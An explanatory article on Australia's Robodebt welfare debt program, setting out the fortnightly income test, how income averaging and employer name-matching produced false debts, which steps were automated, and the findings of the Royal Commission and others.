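# Automated debt raising under Australia's Robodebt program: its scale, who was responsible and what changed

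## Benefit rules, agencies and the program's four versions

Robodebt is the common name for a program the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to search old welfare records for overpayments. A computer compared the wages people had reported while on benefits with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the government spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of a job or a year and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight. Any benefits above what those estimated earnings allowed became debts. The *Letters Patent* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the document that set up a public inquiry in August 2022, record that the Federal Court declared one such demand invalid in November 2019. The government later announced that it would cancel or repay more than 400,000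 debts. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry and delivered its *Report* (2023) on 7 July 2023.

### The fortnightly income test

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for each two-week period depends on the income of that same period. Three quantities fix the amount. The maximum rate is what someone with no other income receives. The income-free area is what a person may earn in the fortnight before the benefit starts to fall, and the withdrawal rate is how much benefit the person loses for each dollar above that. For income above the free area:

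benefit = maximum rate − withdrawal rate × (income − income-free area)

The benefit cannot fall below zero. The dollar amounts vary between benefits and from year to year, so this example uses invented round figures: a maximum rate of $500 a fortnight, an income-free area of $100 and a withdrawal rate of 50 cents in the dollar. Someone who earns $300 in a fortnight is $200 over the free area, so they lose $100 of the benefit and receive $400. If they have no work the next fortnight, the benefit returns to $500.

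The rule is meant to allow that quick recovery. The Royal Commission explained in its report (p. xxiii) that the Act ties entitlement to actual fortnightly income so that help arrives in the weeks when a person earns little or nothing. Such weeks are common. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), a case study of the program as a failed computer project, cites work by the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford showing that most recipients' wages vary greatly over a year.

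The test works only if the paying agency knows a recipient's wages for each fortnight. The agency relied on recipients to report their wages and based their payments on what they reported. Nobody told them that they might have to prove those figures years later. When the program began, the agency advised people on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months.

An overpayment is the amount a person received for a fortnight above what the test allowed. If the worker in the example had reported $100 instead of $300, the agency would have paid $500, which is $100 too much, and that $100 would be the debt. Honest mistakes can cause overpayments, as can lies. Each overpayment belongs to a particular fortnight, so a yearly income total cannot show which fortnights were overpaid, or whether any were.

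A discrepancy, meaning a difference between the income a person reported and the income in tax records, does not by itself establish a debt, because it may have an innocent cause. Employers could give the tax office the whole financial year as the period of work instead of exact dates, so the tax figure might include wages from months when the person was not on benefits and had nothing to report.

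### The agencies

Centrelink, the name most recipients know, was formed by the government in 1997 to handle welfare payments and contact with recipients, according to Clarke and colleagues. In 2011 the government combined it with Medicare, the national health insurance service, in the Department of Human Services (DHS), which has been called Services Australia since 2019. Centrelink remained the payment service within DHS, so writers who blame "Centrelink" and writers who blame "DHS" usually mean the same organisation. DHS conceived and ran Robodebt and sent the letters.

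DHS applied the benefit rules, but the Department of Social Services (DSS), which had its own minister, was responsible for policy and law for most of the benefits concerned. Any DHS proposal about how the government assessed income therefore had to go through DSS, and the Minister for Social Services took the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet in March 2015.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) supplied the income data. Australian employers withhold tax from wages under a system called pay as you go (PAYG) and report to the ATO what they paid each worker, which is why the term PAYG appears in many of the program's documents. The ATO collected these figures to assess yearly tax, which hardly depends on when in the year wages were paid. It had no part in deciding Centrelink entitlements.

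### How staff checked discrepancies before 2015

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that DHS had been matching PAYG data against its own records since 2004. The match turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. Richard Glenn was then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. He relied heavily on what DHS told his office, but the Royal Commission's later account of the old process agrees with his.

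Each of those cases went to a compliance officer, who checked the file and contacted the person, because some differences had a ready explanation. If an overpayment still seemed possible, the officer sent a formal notice under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 requiring payslips or other proof. A current recipient who ignored the notice could lose the benefit, and a former recipient who did so without a reasonable excuse faced up to 12 months in prison.

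If the payslips did not arrive or did not settle the matter, the officer used powers under the same Act to get payroll records from the employer, and could then turn to other third parties. The officer entered the wages for each fortnight into a debt calculator called Multical and raised a debt if it showed an overpayment. The officer could add a ten per cent recovery fee only if satisfied that the person had failed to provide income information, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income, without a reasonable excuse.

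DHS guidelines let officers use income averaging in this process, spreading a yearly ATO figure over the period in question, only after they had tried every other way of finding out the real earnings. Guidelines are weak evidence of what staff do, but the Royal Commission also looked at practice. The law journal LSJ, in *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, quotes its finding that DHS had used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information that gave some assurance about the result.

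This work took time, and DHS did not have the staff to do it for every discrepancy. It had been storing the unreviewed ones since 2010–11. By early 2015 it had several years' worth on file and proposed to review them all.

### The four versions

The Letters Patent assign each case to a version by the date its review began. A case whose review began in January 2017 therefore belongs to the second version, even if the debt notice came months later.

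| Version | First reviews | Last reviews |
|---|---|---|
| PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention | Pilots from early 2015; main program from 1 July 2015 | Mid-2016, when the next version began |
| Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) | About 1 July 2016 | About 10 February 2017 |
| Employment Income Confirmation | About 11 February 2017 | About 30 September 2018 |
| Check and Update Past Income | After about 30 September 2018 | No date given |

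DHS ran the pilots in two stages, first with 1,000 people from a sample for 2010–11, then with 1,600 more from several risk categories across the three years to 2012–13. Staff still did the calculations. In the first stage, officers at one site worked out the fortnightly figures before speaking to the person, while officers at the other did so during the call. Glenn reports that about 70 per cent of the pilot reviews ended in a debt, averaging $2,546. That percentage measures how often the new method produced a debt, not how often people owed money. Only 40 per cent of those who received the first letter got in touch, and half of them went ahead using the ATO's figures.

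From 1 July 2015 DHS applied the method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Officers stopped asking employers for payroll records when they calculated a debt, and they replaced formal notices with an ordinary letter. The letter asked the person to call within 21 days and warned that DHS would otherwise decide using the ATO information. If the person didn't reply, or gave only a partial answer, the officer averaged the ATO figure. Officers had previously used averaging only as a last resort, so the decisive change in method came a year before the automated system.

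The OCI moved this procedure online. DHS released about 1,000 cases into the new system in July 2016 and opened it fully in September. People had to confirm or correct their income through myGov, the government's online account service. If they did not, the system itself averaged their income and issued the debt notice.

Complaints and bad press followed within months, and in February 2017 DHS introduced redesigned letters and screens. Reviews begun from then on were called Employment Income Confirmation. People could now log on without a myGov account, and the letters included a phone number for the compliance team, but DHS kept using averaging. Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, a court document, sets out the instructions in force in February and March 2018. If a former recipient had neither supplied the information nor made contact within 28 days of the first letter, a compliance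 officer had to divide the total in the ATO data evenly among the fortnights of the job. The officer did this step in person but had little to decide under the instructions.

Check and Update Past Income replaced it for reviews begun after about 30 September 2018 and was the last of the four.

### Why names and dates differ between sources

Services Australia's staff guidance, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, uses "Robodebt" to mean the whole Income Compliance Program and lists all four versions under it. Under this usage, the OCI is one version of Robodebt, which lasted about seven months.

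Many writers use "OCI" more loosely. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, gives part of the reason. DHS first called its idea the "PAYG Clean Up" and renamed it the OCI while still working on the proposal. The report uses "OCI" for everything from the 2015 pilot onward, and describes the OCI as pausing in January 2017 and then continuing until 2019. Clarke and colleagues also use it as the name of the whole project. Budget papers call the measure that Cabinet approved "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", and the part of it that became Robodebt "Employment Income Matching".

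The loose usage matters most when someone quotes a number. Glenn wrote in April 2017 about the OCI in the narrow sense, so his figures for OCI debts leave out the manual program before it and everything after it. This omission is large, since review counts in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four in five reviews under the three later versions came after the OCI had ended. Treating the two names as equal also suggests that a computer introduced averaging as the standard response when people did not reply, but officers had been doing it by hand since 2015.

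Start dates vary for a similar reason. Accounts that begin with the first pilots start in early 2015, and the published summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme specifies April. Others begin with the main manual program in July 2015, including *Part A* of the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) account of the disciplinary inquiries and the Federal Court of Australia's class action judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Accounts that focus on automation start in July or September 2016.

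The sources conflict on whether DHS ran its pilots before it submitted the measure for government approval. Glenn wrote that it did. But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Cabinet committee that controls spending approved the measure on 25 March 2015, so a pilot that began in April cannot have informed that decision.

The program's end date depends on which event is counted as its end. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The APSC and the Federal Court use that date, and Services Australia says "late 2019". The Government Response gives mid-2020. By then, no new debts could be raised on averaging alone for half a year, but existing ones remained until the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

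## How income averaging produced a debt

Income averaging turned one ATO total, for a job or a year, into the fortnightly figures that the income test needs. If A is the income in the tax record and n is the number of fortnights DHS spread it over, the assumed income is A/n in each of them. DHS worked out the benefit payable at that income and compared it with what it had paid:

alleged debt = sum, over the fortnights on benefit, of (amount paid − entitlement at income A/n)

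The true debt uses what the person earned in each fortnight:

true debt = sum, over the same fortnights, of (amount paid − entitlement at actual income)

### The period and the income already declared

In the Employment Income Confirmation version, the system divided the ATO total by the number of days in the period of employment, then multiplied by 14 to get a fortnightly amount, according to *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019). Charley Brumby-Rendell, a lawyer at Victoria Legal Aid, prepared the submissions for a court case against the government. The submissions present one side's case, but their account of the calculation rests on facts that both sides had agreed.

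The employer supplied the dates of that period, and Glenn found that the OCI relied on them too. The Royal Commission wrote in its "Overview of Robodebt" (from p. xxiii; much of it appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023) that the period was often the entire financial year, even for people who had worked only part of it. Exact dates could also mislead. Glenn's example is a student who works for two weeks in each holiday break. The employer may report one period from the first day of work to the last, and averaging then assigns wages to all the months between.

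Under Employment Income Confirmation, the averaged amount replaced the income a person had reported each fortnight. DHS told compliance officers not to treat reported income as "suitable information" unless the department had verified it earlier, although averaged ATO data could qualify. The OCI excluded from averaging any fortnights for which a person had already proved their income, for instance with payslips. When someone accounted for only part of the income, the OCI spread the rest over the remaining fortnights.

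### Three worked cases

These cases use the same invented benefit as the earlier example. It pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100, so it reaches zero at an income of $1,100.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses the job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. They correctly report no income and receive $500 each fortnight. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, giving an assumed income of $1,000 a fortnight. The benefit at that income is $50, so DHS appears to have overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person is alleged to owe $5,850 but actually owes nothing.

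The check that selected people for review could make the same error. According to Brumby-Rendell, DHS multiplied the ATO total by the share of the year a person had spent on benefit, then compared the result with the income they had reported. For this worker, half of $26,000 is $13,000, against reported income of nil. Because this calculation assumes even earnings, it produces a large discrepancy from a record with no mistakes.

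Providing only some of their payslips would not have cleared the debt either. If they proved their wages for six of the 13 fortnights they worked, the OCI's rule would spread the remaining $14,000 over the other 20 fortnights of the year. Their assumed income would fall to $700 a fortnight, and they would still face an alleged debt of $3,900.

Averaging gives the correct debt for someone who is on benefit all year, earns $500 every fortnight and reports none of it. The tax record shows $13,000, which averages to the $500 a fortnight they earned. Both formulas give an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $5,200 for the year.

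Averaging can also miss a real debt. For example, someone on benefit all year earns $1,000 in each of two fortnights and nothing in the others, and does not report the income. They should have received $50 in each of those two fortnights instead of $500, so they owe $900. Averaged over the year, their income is about $77 a fortnight, which is below the free area, so the calculation finds no debt.

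Like the person with the $26,000, Deanna Amato, the former student whom Brumby-Rendell represented, had worked for only part of the year. She told the Royal Commission, in evidence quoted by The Conversation, that she worked full-time for the first half of the 2011–12 financial year and then stopped to study. DHS averaged her café wages over the whole year and, in March 2018, demanded $2,924.28 plus a penalty of $291.10.

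The alleged debt was larger than the $2,882.20 she had received for those months in Austudy, a benefit for students. DHS had wrongly included a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing. In 2019, after getting records from her employer and bank, DHS found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight but underpaid her by $485.16 overall. Nearly all of the underpayment was the $482.83 due for the fortnight it had missed, an entitlement close to the $500 in the invented cases.

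### When averaging is exact, too high or too low

Averaging can give the correct total overpayment even when earnings vary. Suppose someone on benefit all year earns $300 and $700 in alternate fortnights and reports none of it. The true overpayments are $100 and $300, or $400 for each pair of fortnights. Using the average income of $500, the overpayment is $200 in each fortnight, which is also $400 per pair. The totals match because every fortnight's income lies between $100 and $1,100, a range in which each extra dollar reduces the benefit by the same 50 cents.

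Averaging produces errors when income falls outside that range. Income below the $100 free area doesn't reduce the benefit, so averaging can hide a debt by spreading a short period of earnings over so many fortnights that the average falls below $100. Averaging can also inflate a debt when earnings are high, because a person can't lose more than the whole benefit in a fortnight. Someone who earns $2,600 in 13 fortnights of the year and nothing in the other 13, while on benefit throughout and reporting nothing, owes $500 for each working fortnight, or $6,500. Their average income is $1,300 a fortnight, which is enough to remove the benefit in all 26 fortnights, so averaging doubles the debt to $13,000.

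The largest errors are likely to occur when the averaging period includes time the person was not on benefit. Averaging then overstates their income for the fortnights on benefit if they earned more per day off benefit than on it, and understates it if they earned less. Overstatement is probably much more common, because people mostly claim benefits when work is scarce.

Averaging can make even an honest report look false. If the person earning $300 and $700 had declared everything, DHS would have paid $400 and $200. The entitlement at the average income is $300, so the quieter fortnight appears overpaid by $100 and the busier one underpaid by $100. These amounts cancel only if DHS offsets underpayments against overpayments. Counting only the overpayments would produce a debt of $1,300 over the year. In Amato's case, an officer discovered the missed fortnight in February 2019 but did not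 offset it against her debt. That was a different kind of underpayment, so it doesn't show how DHS generally treated busy fortnights.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary of the Royal Commission's closing observations (pp. 655 and 659), the program made too little allowance for people who earned nothing, or less than one twenty-sixth of their yearly income, in a fortnight when they were on benefits.

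DHS knew of the problem before it built the system. In operational guidelines that Glenn quotes, it warned staff that averaging income over 12 months would give a wrong result if a person had worked for part of the year and was due the full rate at other times, or if their income varied greatly. It advised staff to find out the actual periods of work. When Glenn asked whether DHS had modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low, it said it had not. He concluded that DHS could not say how many debts were wrong in either direction, or by how much.

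Glenn's complaint files include debts that were partly wrong and debts that were entirely wrong. A casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work received a debt of $3,777.43. He had confirmed the ATO figure online because it was the right total for the year. DHS cut the debt to zero after he supplied more detail. DHS also reduced the debt of a woman with three casual employers from $2,203.24 to $332.21, about a seventh of the original amount, once it used her payslips. People who complain are not a representative sample, and Glenn also wrote that averaging had favoured some recipients.

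He nevertheless judged the OCI's debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The calculator could get the right answer if a person entered every fortnight's income correctly. That defence is weak for anyone who did not, because dividing a yearly total by 26 does not show what they earned in a particular fortnight. Averaging could not prove a debt in law for much the same reason.

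### How uneven recipients' earnings were

Averaging would have done limited damage if most recipients had earned steady wages all year. In *Report to the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Whiteford (2023) used DSS records for 2010–11 to 2018–19 to test whether they had. The report gives his own views, not the Royal Commission's. He set out the main results in The Conversation.

The records covered Newstart, which was the main unemployment benefit, along with Youth Allowance, Austudy and two parenting payments. Recipients of these benefits made up about 91 per cent of the people DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019. Among those with income, the share whose income stayed stable over a financial year was:

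| Benefit | Share with stable income |
|---|---|
| Youth payments | Less than 3% |
| Newstart and Austudy | About 5% |
| Parenting payments | 5–10% |

More than 90 per cent of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their own average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by over $200. If someone's average is near a free area of $100, swings of that size can easily take their income across it.

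Whiteford established that the assumption behind the method was false for nearly everyone with earnings. These figures do not mean that more than 90 per cent of averaged debts were wrong, because uneven income can still average to the right total, as it did for the person earning $300 and $700. But DHS could not tell from a yearly total whose errors would cancel.

His data on movement into and out of benefits are more relevant to the false debts. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point in that year, and there were about 325,000 exits. Most unemployed people and students received payments for only part of a year, and many would have had wages in the rest of it, as Amato did. Students were especially exposed to false debts because the Australian academic year starts around January, halfway through the tax year.

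Casual work explains much of the unevenness. Whiteford cites Australian Bureau of Statistics figures showing that in 2014 nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week and about 53 per cent had pay that varied between pay periods. The proportions had been broadly stable since 2008, so DHS could have looked them up before it designed the program. Irregular hours also made it hard to report earnings accurately. A witness quoted in a Senate committee report of May 2022 (excerpted in barnoldlaw 2022) could not do so while working day, afternoon and night shifts caring for young people. Some discrepancies therefore reflected real mistakes, though averaging was a poor way to measure them.

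Whiteford counts more than 20 changes to social security law since 1980 that encouraged recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. Under the Working Credit, people on unemployment and some other payments could keep more of their benefit when they took work, including irregular work. Students had a similar but more generous scheme, the Income Bank. The policy makes sense, since a few shifts may lead to a steadier job and lower benefit costs in the meantime, but it also increased the number of people with small, irregular wages and a benefit in the same year, for whom averaging was least suitable. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford says averaging's conflict with existing policy "should have been obvious from the start". He had written about averaging in 2017, when he still found it hard to believe that Centrelink was doing it.

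### Other errors in the matched data

False debts also arose because DHS had trouble recognising employers. By its own figures, it rarely confused one person with another. It told Glenn that it sent about 80 million identities to the ATO for matching and got about six million matches back, with only around 20 cases of mistaken identity a year.

The technology blog eigenmagic worked out the cause from a leaked document, former staff and the department's answers to questions. People reporting wages to Centrelink could identify an employer by its Australian Business Number, a unique registration number, or type a name, which Centrelink did not check. When DHS later compared its records with the ATO's, the system tried to match the number first, then the name if that failed. A spelling mistake, or a trading name instead of the registered one, could make the name match fail. Glenn gives the example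 of a worker who wrote "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's.

When a match failed, the system could treat one job as two and count the same wages twice. Suppose someone on the invented benefit earns $200 a fortnight all year, reports every dollar and correctly receives $450 a fortnight. If the ATO's record of the job is under another name, the system adds a second $200. The benefit for someone earning $400 is $350, so the person seems to owe $100 a fortnight, or $2,600 for the year. Averaging doesn't cause this error, because the person's earnings are steady.

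The blog's account depends partly on reports from people with debts, but the Royal Commission later confirmed that failed name matches had duplicated earnings. It also found that the OCI sometimes deleted income people had already declared and treated certain allowances and payments wrongly. Glenn had been more favourable in 2017, when he thought the system's rules captured leave pay, allowances and other unusual income accurately if people entered them correctly. He was judging the rules, while the Royal Commission had six more years of evidence about how the system worked in practice.

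DHS defended the name matching by saying it had used the same process when staff did the reviews. The matching was the same, but a compliance officer could look up the business or ask the person where they had worked, and learn that "Maccas" and McDonald's were one employer before raising a debt.

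## Which steps were automated, from data match to debt notice

Under the OCI, a case could go from the data match to a debt notice without an officer opening the file. This happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She stopped working for an employer in November 2010, moved away and claimed Newstart, but the tax record showed the job lasting all of 2010–11. In 2016 the OCI spread the pay over the whole year, and she received a debt notice for $5,874.53, although she owed nothing.

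### Matching and selection

For each financial year, DHS first compiled a file of everyone who had received income support, with their names, dates of birth and past addresses. DHS left out tax file numbers, the ATO's unique numbers for taxpayers, because the law restricted their use in data matching. The ATO looked for each person in its records and sent DHS the income that they and their employers had reported. The ATO also rated the reliability of its data, and DHS used only data with the top three ratings.

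DHS's software then put the dates into a common format and ignored trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in a company's name. It ranked the discrepancies by risk, using factors such as their size and how long the person had been on benefits that year. Before releasing an old case to the OCI, DHS ran the match again in case the person had since amended a tax return.

The result was a list of people to contact. Glenn was satisfied that DHS had not changed this stage for the OCI, except that it went much further down the list. Staff had already worked through the riskier discrepancies by hand, and the OCI received the rest, which were less likely to be real overpayments. The OCI was also the version in which people had the least contact with staff.

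DHS already had the information that would have cleared Ms H. Centrelink had contacted her employer on 6 December 2010 and confirmed that she had finished work on 26 November. But the data match compared income totals, so this note on her record did not affect the result.

Selection rules also excluded some people, including those who were legally blind, recently bereaved or affected by a natural disaster. DHS planned to send others a letter asking them to phone, so that staff could help with the review or complete it for them. This group included people in remote areas, people who needed an interpreter and anyone with a vulnerability indicator, which is a marker on a jobseeker's record for problems such as mental illness, homelessness or addiction. But DHS held these reviews back, apart from a small number in the pilot and in early July 2016.

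The software could recognise people as vulnerable only if their records carried a vulnerability indicator. Centrelink used these indicators to judge whether jobseekers could meet their obligations, so someone who became ill after leaving benefits might not have one. DHS also decided that the indicators for released prisoners and people with significant caring responsibilities were irrelevant to these reviews, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Some indicators expired automatically, and for current recipients DHS counted only those still on the record. The Royal Commission later recommended that Services Australia stop indicators from expiring automatically and speak to people before removing one.

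### The letter and the deadline

The OCI automatically sent the initiation letter to the person's myGov account, with a text message if they had signed up for one, or to the last postal address Centrelink had. The letter attached the ATO figures, gave the person 21 days to "confirm" them online, and warned that DHS would otherwise use those figures. If the person had not gone online within 14 days, the system sent a reminder. The process did not require an officer to check that either letter had arrived.

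Sending letters to a postal address or myGov account was a poor way to reach people who had left benefits years earlier. Glenn describes a Ms B, who was overseas when her letters went to her parents' house, where she had not lived for years. Ms G's letters went to a myGov account she had set up only for Medicare. After officers reassessed the debts, Ms B's fell from $1,441.64 to $267.51 and Ms G's from $2,914.20 to $610.07.

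Until 20 January 2017 the letter had no phone number. DHS ran a compliance helpline, but people had to log in to the online system to find the number in its help section, or wait until they received a debt notice. Many called Centrelink's general lines instead, where they waited longer and often reached staff who knew little about the OCI. Many records carried a standard instruction for those staff to refer callers to their online accounts.

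The word "confirm" also misled people such as the casual security guard, who accepted a correct yearly total without knowing that DHS would average it.

The 2015 pilots had already shown DHS that most people would not reply, a much higher share than was assumed in the budget process (p. 123 of the Royal Commission's report, cited by the Attorney-General's Department).

### The online review and the search for payslips

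People who logged in worked through several screens showing the ATO figures. They could accept the figures or enter their own employers, dates and pay, and they had to declare that the information was correct. The software accepted entries within set tolerances and flagged others as errors. A compliance officer either fixed the error and returned the case to the system or assessed it by hand. If someone said they had never worked for a listed employer, the online process stopped and an officer was supposed to phone them.

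Staff therefore saw some OCI cases, but mostly those in which the person had already managed to enter a correction. Ms D, the woman with three casual employers, had payslips, a diary of her hours and a tax return, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly pay. She told Glenn that she was only asked to confirm her employers and yearly totals. DHS replied that the system would have used a breakdown if she had provided one. She requested a reassessment online and, by her account, received a text at 2 am the next day saying that DHS had upheld the debt.

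Some people had no records to enter. Through the Online Compliance Intervention, the Department of Human Services (DHS) asked about wages from as long as six years earlier, while the Australian Taxation Office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Some employers had closed, changed payroll systems or paid in cash. DHS had always accepted bank statements when nothing better was available, but its staff told several complainants that it would accept only payslips.

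The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a 2017 Senate inquiry report, also records that finding this evidence had previously been largely the department's job. Under the OCI, people had to obtain the records themselves or accept an estimate, and they did not have the department's power to compel employers to provide records. People were not legally required to reply, but the estimate applied to anyone who did not.

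*Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's project team, compares the OCI with Centrelink's fortnightly reporting tool and the ATO's online tax return, which also rely on people to enter their own income. Both ask current or recent users about recent income, and people generally know in advance to keep the records. Many OCI users had left Centrelink years before and had not been warned to keep their records.

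### The calculation and the debt notice

The OCI averaged the ATO figure if a person accepted the yearly total, accounted for only part of it or didn't reply. It also did so if the person entered figures outside the tolerances and could not support them, which was the only one of these situations where an officer had to consider the case.

The system also added the ten per cent recovery fee, which an officer previously had to justify. People were shown a question about whether personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income, and the system charged the fee if they answered no or did not answer. Glenn pointed out that people saw this question before they knew they had a debt. Anyone who believed they had reported correctly had little reason to answer yes. A person could also be charged the fee after declaring all their income, if Centrelink had failed to record it.

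The system then issued the debt notice, which gave the amount, any fee and instructions to go online for details. Normal debt recovery followed, which in Ms G's case included an automatic referral to a debt collector.

In Chapter 17 of its report, on automated decision-making, the Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" under the OCI (p. 477). Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote this finding and its consequence, that DHS issued debts based on wrong or wrongly applied data without any review. This is compatible with Glenn's account of officers handling errors, because an officer became involved only if the person or the software raised a problem, and no problem was raised if the person didn't reply.

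Cases that reached an officer could still be decided wrongly. Ms H reported her finishing date online on 3 November 2016 and uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. On 23 November a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked for the employer all year. DHS then mistakenly sent her a letter saying that she need take no further action, but on 2 December a debt collector demanded the full amount. When she asked DHS to contact the employer, staff told her that this was her responsibility. She got the debt reduced to zero on 18 January 2017.

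Ms H successfully contested her debt without payslips, but it took her 11 weeks, and DHS had held the answer for six years. Her case suggests that Murray and colleagues put it a little too strongly when they argue that people without payslips often had debts they effectively could not contest.

### A system of fixed rules

The OCI was rule-based software and did not use machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from large amounts of data. People wrote every rule, including the one that applied averaging when the deadline passed. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* likewise says that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. Murray and colleagues describe the algorithm as comparatively simple and conclude that its harms were entirely predictable.

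The Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The rules DHS coded applied until someone changed them. An officer who saw that an average made no sense for a casual worker could ask another question, but the OCI could do so only if DHS had written a rule for that situation.

The problem was how DHS designed the program to handle cases where it lacked real fortnightly wages, rather than the use of fixed rules itself. Glenn found the OCI's rules clear and auditable, and a program that applies the fortnightly income test to real fortnightly wages may well make fewer mistakes than a tired officer.

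The consulting firm Deloitte examined the system for the Royal Commission, which published the work as Deloitte's own views. Deloitte's *Use of data and automation in the Robodebt Scheme*, dated March 2023, accompanies process maps that show how data passed between DHS and the ATO and how DHS used it to raise debts. IDM reports that Elea Wurth of Deloitte told the Commission the program lacked governance, controls and risk management. The Commission also criticised a lack of care and skill in the design.

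DHS should have known good practice, since it had belonged to the working group behind the government's 2007 guide to automated decisions, according to Meers and colleagues. Yet it did not consult the government's digital design office while developing and testing the OCI. It later worked with the office's successor on the redesign in February 2017, which it tested with 26 customers.

### What DHS restored after February 2017

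Software matched the records and ranked the discrepancies in every version. The later steps differed:

| Version | What staff did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention | Took calls, entered the wages people gave, averaged the ATO figure if a reply was missing or incomplete, and calculated the debt | Matched and ranked records |
| OCI | Ran the helpline and handled entries the system rejected | Sent letters, ran the online review, averaged income, calculated the debt and fee, and issued the notice |
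| Employment Income Confirmation | Phoned people who had not completed the review after two reminders, took over disputed or complex cases, and carried out a manual step before averaging | Ran the online review and calculated a provisional result |
| Check and Update Past Income | Dealt with people by phone, with labour-hire workers filling staff shortages | Ran reviews on a new platform |

The February changes made it easier for people to get their letters and respond. DHS sent the first letter and first reminder by registered post, checked its other programs for newer addresses and gave people 28 days from the day the letter arrived to respond. A new calculator estimated gross pay from bank deposits. Officers took over if a person disputed any part of the assessment or had neither payslips nor bank statements. People could also see a provisional result before DHS raised a debt.

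Not every change helped. The letter of 20 January 2017 printed the helpline number in bold on its first page, but the February version moved it to the back in ordinary type. People who accepted a provisional result could no longer reopen the case online, as they could under the OCI. Glenn's report states in one passage that DHS had stopped automatically charging a recovery fee to people who never replied, but in another that it would continue to do so.

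The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, removed some of the automation by requiring a manual step before DHS calculated an averaged debt (p. 166). It concluded that he wanted to make the system work better but also to repair the system's public image. The Attorney-General's Department notes a pause in averaging from February to August 2017 for people who had received a letter but had not started or finished their review (p. 162).

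After the pause, DHS went back to averaging. It used averaging in calculating about 52 to 66 per cent of debts across the three financial years from 2017–18 (p. 276). An officer now carried out the manual step, under an instruction to divide the total evenly. DHS did not restore the officer's duty to seek actual wages from an employer before using an average. It accepted Glenn's recommendation to use its powers for people who asked for help and could not get the records themselves, but this did not help people who had never replied.

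The return of staff may have prevented some debts. About 48 per cent of people who received a first letter under Employment Income Confirmation had no debt raised against them (p. 276), compared with about 20 per cent of completed reviews from letters sent in the OCI's first six months. The comparison is rough, because the pause in averaging would also have reduced the number of debts, and the 48 per cent may include people whose reviews were unfinished.

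DHS had also expected the online system to need few staff. Instead, the department had to bring in many short-term and labour-hire workers to handle enquiries, and the Royal Commission judged the online component an abject failure (p. xxviii).

### Whether technology was to blame

Paul Henman, an Australian scholar of digital government, argues that Robodebt was not a technology failure. Nataliya Ilyushina, a research fellow quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, similarly blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do, and compares the program to giving a task to an underqualified employee. Murray and colleagues give more weight to the loss of human oversight. The Royal Commission did too, calling the removal of human intervention "a key factor", according to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

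Several pieces of evidence support Henman. Averaging produced wrong debts even without the OCI. In 2014, before building the system, DHS compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand. According to the Attorney-General's Department, just over 95 per cent differed (p. 42), though that figure does not show how many were too high. During the manual program, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that staff could not gather the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy properly (p. 126). Averaging also continued after DHS put a person back into the process in 2017.

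Automation made errors harder to catch. In the manual program, everyone who replied spoke to an officer who could listen to their explanation and enter the right figures. The OCI removed that conversation for most people, so officers had no chance to recognise an employer's nickname or a reasonable excuse for not declaring income. It also allowed DHS to plan about 783,000 reviews in one year, compared with the 20,000 or so that staff had managed, so an error in the rules could affect far more people before anyone noticed it.

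The two causes are also harder to separate than Henman's argument suggests. Meers and colleagues explain that DHS decided to accept averaged data so that the system could raise a debt without an officer obtaining payroll records. They call this decision fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale. Staff used averaging in a manual program before the software was ready, but that program was an interim version of the process DHS was designing for the computer. DHS had already lowered its standard of evidence to suit the automation.

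Meers and colleagues accept that the method of calculating debts had not changed, only the quality of the information used. That is true of the arithmetic, but the Royal Commission found that the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, made a false statement when she told staff in January 2017 that there had been no change in how DHS assessed income (p. 171).

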